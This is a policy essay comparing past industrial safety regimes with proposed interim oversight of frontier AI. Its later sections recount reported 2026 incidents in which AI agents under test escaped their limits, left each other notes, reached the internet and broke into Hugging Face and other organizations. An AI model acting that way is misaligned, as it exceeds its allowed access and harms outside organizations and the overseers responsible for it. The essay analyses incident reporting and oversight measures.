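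The government lifted the second suspension seven weeks early, once it had new rules ready. But it did not approve the first new permit for this kind of drilling until the end of February 2011, partly because companies had to show that they could contain a leak, so the pause lasted about nine months in practice. The government estimated that the suspension temporarily reduced Gulf Coast employment by 8,000 to 12,000 jobs.

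### The emergency drilling rules

The new drilling rules took effect at once, and the regulator invited comments afterward. They required an engineer to certify the design of each well's casing and cement, and an independent expert to confirm that the blowout preventer could cut through the drill pipe. These requirements addressed the technical causes of the disaster much more directly than the pending management rule did.

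The emergency rules still did not address part of the problem. In March 2011, five months after they took effect, investigators reported that the pipe had buckled and moved off center, where the blades could not cut it properly. A blowout preventer could have passed the new check and failed in the same way. The government did not require equipment to center the pipe until it issued another rule in 2016. An agency that writes an emergency rule before the investigation ends should expect to revise it.

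That October, the renamed regulator, BOEMRE (2010), published the final safety management rule, which made the industry's whole voluntary standard mandatory, not just the four areas in the proposal. Companies could still use their own qualified staff to audit their systems. The Department of the Interior's *Salazar, Bromwich Announce Proposed Rule to Further Strengthen Workplace Safety* (2011) announced a proposal to extend the rule, and the final extension in 2013 required accredited outside auditors.

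The presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon spill wanted the oil industry to create a body like the inspectorate the nuclear industry runs for itself. The American Petroleum Institute set up the Center for Offshore Safety in 2011, although the commission had warned against letting a lobby group run such a body.

### How nuclear companies came to inspect one another

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misunderstood what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the reactor's core melted. A similar valve had stuck open at Ohio's Davis-Besse plant 18 months earlier, and operators there had made a similar mistake, but no effective warning had reached Three Mile Island.

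The industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December. Every company that runs a US nuclear plant belongs to it. About every two years, INPO sends a team of around 20 people, including experts borrowed from other companies, to each plant for two weeks. They watch the staff at work, then grade the plant from 1 to 5. INPO also collects reports of near misses and warns other plants about them, which would have helped at Three Mile Island.

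INPO puts pressure on companies mainly through embarrassment, as it cannot fine them or close their plants. At a private meeting each year, the chief executives of all the companies learn how each plant did. They care because an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them, as the title of *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) suggests.

Insurance also gives nuclear companies a financial reason to support oversight by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The owner of Three Mile Island had $300 million of property insurance, but the cleanup cost about $1 billion. Nuclear companies then created a mutual insurer, which requires its members to belong to INPO and considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums. If one plant has an expensive accident, the insurer can ask the other members for more money.

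The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, can withhold reactor licenses and impose fines, which INPO cannot do. After the accident, the NRC stopped licensing new reactors for almost a year. In 1980, Congress raised its maximum fine from $5,000 to $100,000 per violation.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows why INPO needed the NRC. INPO identified the plant's bad management early and criticized the plant for years, but did not get enough improvement. In March 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that control room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote to the owner's board to condemn the company's management, and the two top executives left. The NRC did not allow the plant to restart until 1989.

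### Did INPO make plants safer?

Rees conducted more than 100 interviews and found that safety practices were appalling before the accident and improved dramatically afterward, and that INPO was a powerful cause of the improvement. The industry's statistics also improved. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two in 1990. US reactors' output rose from 56% of the maximum possible in 1980 to 66% in 1990 and 88% in 2000.

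Neither measure is ideal. An emergency shutdown often means that something has gone wrong, but a plant with few of them can still be at risk of a rare, severe accident. High output could mean that a plant is well run or that its owner is reluctant to close it for repairs.

Other things also changed besides INPO. *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry* credits federal officials as well as the industry with strict new standards. The NRC ordered changes to equipment and training and placed its own inspectors at every plant. Operators gained experience, and in the late 1990s specialist companies began buying plants from local utilities and running them for more hours. Every nuclear company joined INPO, so there were no similar plants outside it for comparison. Interviews can show how INPO influenced managers, but not how much of the improvement would have happened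 without it.

*Who the Hell is Regulating Who?*, a report by the watchdog group POGO, accused the regulator, the NRC, of letting safety problems fester for years. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* describes how Congress turned against strict enforcement in the 1990s. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten a hole almost through the lid of the reactor vessel. INPO had not caught the problem on its visits, and the NRC had let the owner postpone an inspection.

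By 2010, INPO had about 400 staff and a budget of about $100 million, funded mainly by companies' dues. It keeps its grades and reports secret so that companies will speak openly. A federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that the NRC could withhold from the public the INPO reports it had received. The regulator gets useful information from this arrangement, but outsiders cannot judge whether INPO is too lenient.

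Even so, INPO had advantages over Responsible Care, the chemical industry's program, which for years had neither outside inspections nor real penalties. A nuclear company that left INPO would lose its insurance and attract the NRC's attention.

### Comparing the three cases

| | Recombinant DNA | Offshore drilling | Nuclear power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Interim rules seven months after the call for a halt | Suspension in 38 days, emergency rules in six months | Inspectorate in about nine months |
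| Legal footing | None for the halt, then conditions on grants | Power to suspend leases, and emergency rulemaking | Private membership, with insurance and a licensing regulator behind it |
| Independence | Scientists judged their own field, and NIH both funded and supervised it | Government regulator | Industry pays, but visiting inspectors come from outside the plant, and the NRC is separate |
| Exit | Conference within months, then revision as knowledge grew | Fixed end date, though new permits took longer | None, because INPO is permanent |

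The government could stop drilling fastest because it already had the legal power, but opponents could challenge its use of that power in court. The scientists' halt was voluntary, so nobody could sue to overturn it, and nobody could have enforced it if a laboratory had refused.

Exit conditions mattered in each temporary measure. Scientists could accept the halt partly because a meeting was coming. The drilling suspension had an end date, but companies did not know what they would have to prove to get a permit afterward, so the date was less informative than it seemed. Everyone expected the NIH rules to change, but NIH had no procedure for changing them.

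INPO supplemented a permanent regulator, so it did not have to end. That role also makes it weak evidence that an industry body could protect the public while no regulator exists.

### How AI development compares

Frontier AI resembles gene splicing in 1974 in that few organizations can do the most advanced work and experts in the field have warned about it. But frontier developers depend on investors and customers who expect new models, while most of the biologists depended on public grants. Berg doubted that the Asilomar approach would work as well for issues that involve economic self-interest.

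The biologists also needed only a meeting and some containment rules, which they could arrange within months. Nobody knows how long it would take to learn to control a highly capable AI model, so an AI pause without a clear exit condition could last for years. A narrow pause on particular experiments would be easier to keep than a halt to all frontier training, provided outsiders could detect a breach.

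The biologists also stopped together in 1974, whereas Anthropic had promised to pause even if its competitors continued. Their halt is therefore no evidence that one company can sustain a pause alone.

A government that suspended all frontier training after one developer's accident would probably face Judge Feldman's objection and need evidence that other developers shared the fault. The break-ins at Anthropic and Meta would have supplied some, because they came from the same mistake in tests involving the same contractor. But the US government would first need a law like the one that let it suspend drilling. The EU's AI Office is closer to having that power because it can restrict a model's sale, but its authority over models that stay in a laboratory is uncertain.

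AI developers are exposed to each other's failures to some extent. A catastrophe at one would probably bring strict rules for all, and OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 led Anthropic to search its own records. But this shared exposure is weaker than in nuclear power. Most nuclear companies in 1979 were local monopolies, so they could pass the cost of safety on to their customers and tell each other how to prevent accidents without losing business. An AI developer may gain customers when a competitor has problems, and it may regard its safety methods as trade secrets.

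An AI inspectorate would also have less to measure. INPO could count shutdowns per reactor and compare plants that did the same job with similar equipment. AI developers do not publish comparable figures for how often their models escape control in testing.

The largest difference is that a nuclear company risks losing its insurance and license if it ignores its inspectors, whereas no insurer or federal regulator has that power over a US frontier AI developer. An AI inspectorate could therefore criticize a company like Peach Bottom's owner for years without getting it to change.

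## Which interim measures would suit frontier AI?

The most useful interim measure for frontier AI would be a duty to report incidents quickly, including those that happen while a company is still training or testing a model. This would cost little and cover the kind of event that US law missed in the summer of 2026. A reporting duty would not be enough alone, because no US regulator could have ordered OpenAI to stop the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face. Several bills and company proposals would add stronger powers, but none had become law by early December.

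### Six measures compared

| Measure | Function it preserves | Speed of adoption | Power required | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on weakening published frameworks | Standard | Months | A new law | Companies weaken their promises before it starts |
| Early incident reporting that covers internal tests | Information | Weeks under an existing power, otherwise months or years | Power to demand reports | Companies don't look for incidents, or nobody acts on the reports |
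| Outside evaluators with guaranteed access | Independent check | Weeks by contract, longer by law | A contract or a right of inspection | Evaluators soften criticism to keep their access |
| Protected whistleblowing | Information | Months | Employment law and someone to hear complaints | Help arrives after the employee has lost the job |
| Compulsory insurance | Consequences | Years | A new law and willing insurers | Nobody will insure the largest harms |
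| Provisional release conditions | Standard and consequences | Weeks under an existing power, otherwise months or years | Power to block a release | Models that stay in-house never reach the checkpoint |

How fast a government can act depends mainly on the powers it already has. In October 2023, President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a law about supplying national defense, to make developers report on their most powerful models. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. A similar order could restore reporting without a new law from Congress, but a later president could revoke it too.

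A ban on weakening frameworks would fix a fault in SB 53, which holds a company to a promise only until the company deletes it. Revisions often tighten some commitments while loosening others, so someone would have to decide what counts as weakening. The ban would be easiest to apply if it covered only a few promises that an outsider can check, such as letting an outside laboratory test each model.

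Outside testing already happens by invitation. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes how outside teams have used their own methods to test early versions of the company's models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, they looked at deception, hacking and several other dangers. But OpenAI coordinates these tests, and an evaluator who publishes a harsh report has no right to test again. Guaranteed access would remove the pressure to soften findings, especially if someone other than the developer chose and paid the evaluator.

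Compulsory insurance would probably come too late for the period before mandatory oversight begins, since insurers have few past AI accidents on which to base premiums. Requiring cover for smaller harms, such as break-ins, would be more realistic than requiring it for catastrophes.

### OpenAI's request to California

On 21 August 2026 OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that developers would have to monitor those models for serious incidents and strengthen security throughout development. OpenAI defined these incidents as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise its confidential information.

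That definition covers the break-in at Hugging Face, but it might not cover the warning signs in May. Agents that leave notes for one another or reach the internet without permission do not necessarily threaten another company's secrets. The definition might not cover the German website either, where the agents posted their messages on public pages. Lawyers may disagree about what "could" covers, but a safer definition would include any model that gets around the limits on its test.

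The monitoring duty may be the more valuable half of the request, because without it AI developers could avoid reporting incidents by not looking for them, as carmakers can under the federal crash reporting order.

The request came in the last days of California's legislative session, and it was unclear whether legislators had time to act. In November, Ziosi and colleagues still listed better reporting of serious incidents as something California needed to achieve. OpenAI did not say whether it would monitor its models in training if the amendments failed.

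### The bills in Congress

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has proposed an AI Safety Board inside the Commerce Department. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), the board would set enforceable technical standards. Developers would have to write safety plans and give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. They would also have to report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours for imminent threats to national security.

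The 45-day rule would not cover models that a company never releases, including the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack. The reporting rule could cover them, depending on how the final text defined an incident.

Senator Warner's earlier bill, from July, was weaker. PolicyRisk's summary, *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*, describes access for the National Security Agency (NSA) 21 days before release, with fines of at least $100,000 a day. The government could not have blocked a release or made a company fix what the tests found, according to the law firm King & Spalding's *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access*. A July text published by Senator Warner's office (2026) defines a safety incident as an event that "materially increases the risk" of danger to life, health, property or the environment, which could include a near miss. But the office described the bill's incident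 reporting system as voluntary.

On 29 September Warner asked the Senate to pass the newer bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if a single senator objects. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected, saying that the bill gave the board and the department too much authority and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges". The Senate never voted on the bill's merits. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reports that Warner promised to continue but expected Congress to be away until after the November election.

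Cruz had been negotiating a different bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators might introduce it the following week. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the draft would have given AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, but also overridden state AI laws. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by the end of the month.

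The override could create a new accountability gap. If a federal law cancelled SB 53 immediately but did not impose its own duties until a year later, large developers would have less oversight that year than they have now. Congress could prevent this by keeping state laws in force until the federal enforcement date. In September, organizations including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute asked the Senate to go further and let states keep stronger rules permanently. In their letter, published by ARI (2026), they also called for mandatory independent audits and for standards set by government instead of companies.

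House members have written narrower bills. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), by Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas, would require developers to report certain dangerous incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days of discovering them. These include a model's attempts to evade human oversight, according to PYMNTS. But the department would have 180 days to decide which models the law covers. Even if Congress had passed the bill in June 2026, when Moran introduced it, developers might not have known whether it applied to them until late December.

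*The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill published by Representative Lori Trahan's office, has a shorter deadline of 72 hours. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, notes that three of the bill's four triggers for a report require no harm. The bill would also have Congress's auditors check each year whether AI auditors remain independent of the companies they audit. A separate "kill switch" bill, which Baeza Garcia (2026) described in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. Congress had enacted none of these by early December.

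### What the heads of the companies want

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes a law requiring risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators stationed inside AI companies. The government could block risky training, and a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This waiting period would cover a company's internal use of its models, which release conditions do not. Amodei opposes a general pause. The proposal is only an outline and has no legal force. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg*, so the White House is unlikely to help pass it in Congress.

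OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed on 30 November that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The suggested measure is perplexity, which reflects how badly a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and a better model has a lower perplexity.

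If every leading developer accepted the limits, none would fall behind competitors by waiting. Anthropic said that risk was why it dropped its own promise to pause. But the proposal needs a good measure of capability and someone to judge the safeguards. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Two models could predict text equally well but differ greatly in their ability to hack. Kaplan offered to collaborate, but the companies have not agreed on any limits.

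Competitors that agree to slow down may also break antitrust law. An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would protect companies that jointly delay or limit training, testing or release to reduce security risks, if they first notified the attorney general in writing. The notice would give the government information about the agreement but no power to enforce it.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body for AI. It could give developers common tests and spare legislators from writing technical details into law. The body is still only a proposal and, like the nuclear industry's inspectorate, would need the backing of a regulator or insurer.

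### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Chan (2026) gives both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

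Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said talking to METR was part of the job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor, and the researchers' letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

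The public evidence does not show who is right. OpenAI did not say what information the researchers had mishandled. A company has good reason to control details that could help someone steal a model or attack its network, but it could also apply a reasonable rule more strictly to employees who cause it trouble. An outsider would need to see the messages and compare similar cases to tell which happened.

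SB 53 offers limited help in a dispute like this. It protects employees who work on safety risks if they report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to act. METR is none of these, so if Korbak's account is correct, the law might not protect what he told METR, even if he described a serious danger.

A federal bill, S. 1792, would protect employees who report a company's failure to respond to substantial AI dangers, even if the company had broken no specific law, according to a summary by Congress Docket. It would also protect former employees. The bill should also clearly protect communication with outside evaluators, because an evaluator who hears only from managers may not know what to ask for.

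Protection also has to work quickly. A researcher who wins a case after two years will have missed two generations of models, and colleagues will have watched what happened in the meantime. The three researchers said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the firings had already discouraged open disagreement. Once an investigation found reasonable cause to believe a complaint, a labor agency could order the company to take the employee back without waiting for a hearing on the company's objections. US law already allows this for people who report fraud at listed companies. For an employee with access to dangerous information, the agency could instead order paid leave, which would provide an income without restoring that access.

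The researchers also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company. A month earlier, Blumenthal had complained that changes at OpenAI made its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, "even less auditable". Whistleblowers matter more as models become harder for outsiders to examine, because employees may be the only people who can see a problem.

### Replaying May to August 2026

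Suppose a US authority had been receiving reports about internal tests since the start of May 2026. The table counts each deadline from 31 May, taken here as the day OpenAI staff noticed the agents' unauthorized activity, and from 5 July, when OpenAI opened a formal security incident. The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July.

| Deadline | Where it comes from | Due, counting from 31 May | Due, counting from 5 July |
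|---|---|---|---|
| 72 hours | FRONTIER Act, and Warner's September bill for imminent threats | 3 June | 8 July |
| 7 days | AI Incident Reporting Act | 7 June | 12 July |
| 15 days | SB 53 | 15 June | 20 July |
| 30 days | Warner's September bill for other incidents | 30 June | 4 August |

Every deadline would have produced a report before the attack if counted from the day an employee noticed, but only the 72-hour deadline would have if counted from the formal incident. Legislators who argue about the number of days could therefore miss the more important choice of when the deadline starts to run.

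Now suppose the authority had a seven-day deadline that ran from the first employee's discovery and covered any model that got around its limits.

| Date | What the authority would have known | What it would still have been missing |
|---|---|---|
| 7 June | OpenAI's agents had left notes for one another, and one had reached the internet | Whether they would attack anyone |
| 11 July | The agents' traffic had crashed OpenAI's software store a week earlier | That the attack was starting that day |
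| 16 July | Someone had broken into Hugging Face | Who had done it |
| 21 July | OpenAI's agents were responsible | That Anthropic's models had broken into three organizations |
| 31 July | Anthropic's cases, already public for a day | Possibly Meta's case, which became public on 5 August |
| Late August | The outside investigators' findings on the July attack | A full account of what OpenAI's staff had known in May |

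The June report would have been the most valuable. The authority could have asked OpenAI how its agents had reached the internet and whether they had done anything there. Most of the edits to the German website came in one week that month, so a search might have found them as they happened. On 16 July, an official who remembered the report could have asked OpenAI whether its agents had attacked Hugging Face, four days before OpenAI made the connection itself.

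The authority could also have warned other developers. Anthropic found its own break-ins within about three days of OpenAI's public disclosure. If an anonymous warning in mid-June had prompted the same search, Anthropic might have found its April case more than a month earlier. It could then have told the contractor about the open internet connection, which might have prevented later break-ins in the same series of tests.

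But the authority could not have ordered OpenAI to stop testing, and OpenAI was free to resume its hacking tests after rebuilding the software store in July. California's emergency office can receive reports but cannot suspend an experiment. The authority also could not have warned Hugging Face specifically, because nobody knew in June that the agents would go there. It would not have known about Anthropic's April case until Anthropic looked for it.

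A narrow condition on testing would have addressed the largest of these limits. A developer whose model escaped a test environment would have to stop similar tests until an outside evaluator confirmed that the escape route was closed. That might have delayed OpenAI's tests past 11 July. It would have prevented the attack only if the evaluator had found the weakness, and OpenAI's own engineers had rebuilt the system and still failed to contain the agents.

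### Objections and replies

Sacks' complaint about regulatory capture has some basis. Large developers can handle legal fees, evaluations and a 45-day wait more easily than small competitors can, and insurance premiums could put small competitors at an even greater disadvantage. Reporting is much less of a burden. US vehicle companies spend an average of about 175 hours a year on crash reports. An AI law could also exempt developers below a certain size. Competition is a problem for purely voluntary restraint too. A Google DeepMind employee quoted by The Next Web doubted that xAI would ever slow down voluntarily and said that only the leaders were in a position to.

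Standards written too early can lock in the wrong tests. Ziosi and colleagues also warn that waiting for better evidence leaves people exposed to serious harm. Even perplexity, a basic measure of ability, is disputed. This is a good reason to begin with reports and access, which produce evidence, and to give any interim technical standard an end date. The reporting duty should continue until a permanent one is enforceable, so that it cannot lapse by accident.

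Reports about AI incidents could help attackers by describing an unpatched weakness or a way around a safeguard. Roll Call reported in September that news of AI models hacking into government databases was becoming more common. Warner's July bill included NSA access to model weights, so a theft from the government could have been as damaging as one from the developer. Officials could reduce the danger by testing models on the developer's premises and leaving working attack methods out of written reports. They could publish a summary once the developer had fixed the problem.

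A weak regulator could make this paperwork useless. In *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), Warner and four other Democratic senators complained that federal reviews of new models were unpredictable and used unclear standards. Giving the same administration more power is awkward for Warner, though Cruz's wish for independent judges partly answers that concern. Courts are slow in an emergency, so an agency could have the power to order a stop of, say, ten days, but need a judge's approval to extend it. Also sending reports to state officials and a congressional committee would make them harder for one agency to ignore.

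A ban on weakening frameworks faces the most difficult objection, which is that it could discourage companies from promising anything. Suppose Northmoor, the invented developer, expects a public promise of outside testing to bring in $5 million in extra business and cost $3 million. Northmoor would gain $2 million. But suppose a law forbids it to withdraw the promise, and there is a 20% chance that the test will become obsolete and cost another $20 million to continue. The expected extra cost is $4 million, so Northmoor would lose $2 million on average and would do better not to make the promise.

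An exemption could change that result. If an independent evaluator could release Northmoor from an obsolete test after it had spent $5 million, the expected extra cost would fall to $1 million and the promise would again be worth making. Legislators could also apply the ban only to promises published before the bill appeared. It would then be too late for companies to delete old promises, and they would have no reason to avoid new ones unless they expected the next law to do the same. Requiring every large developer to accept outside testing would avoid the problem altogether, because developers could no longer escape testing by making no promises.
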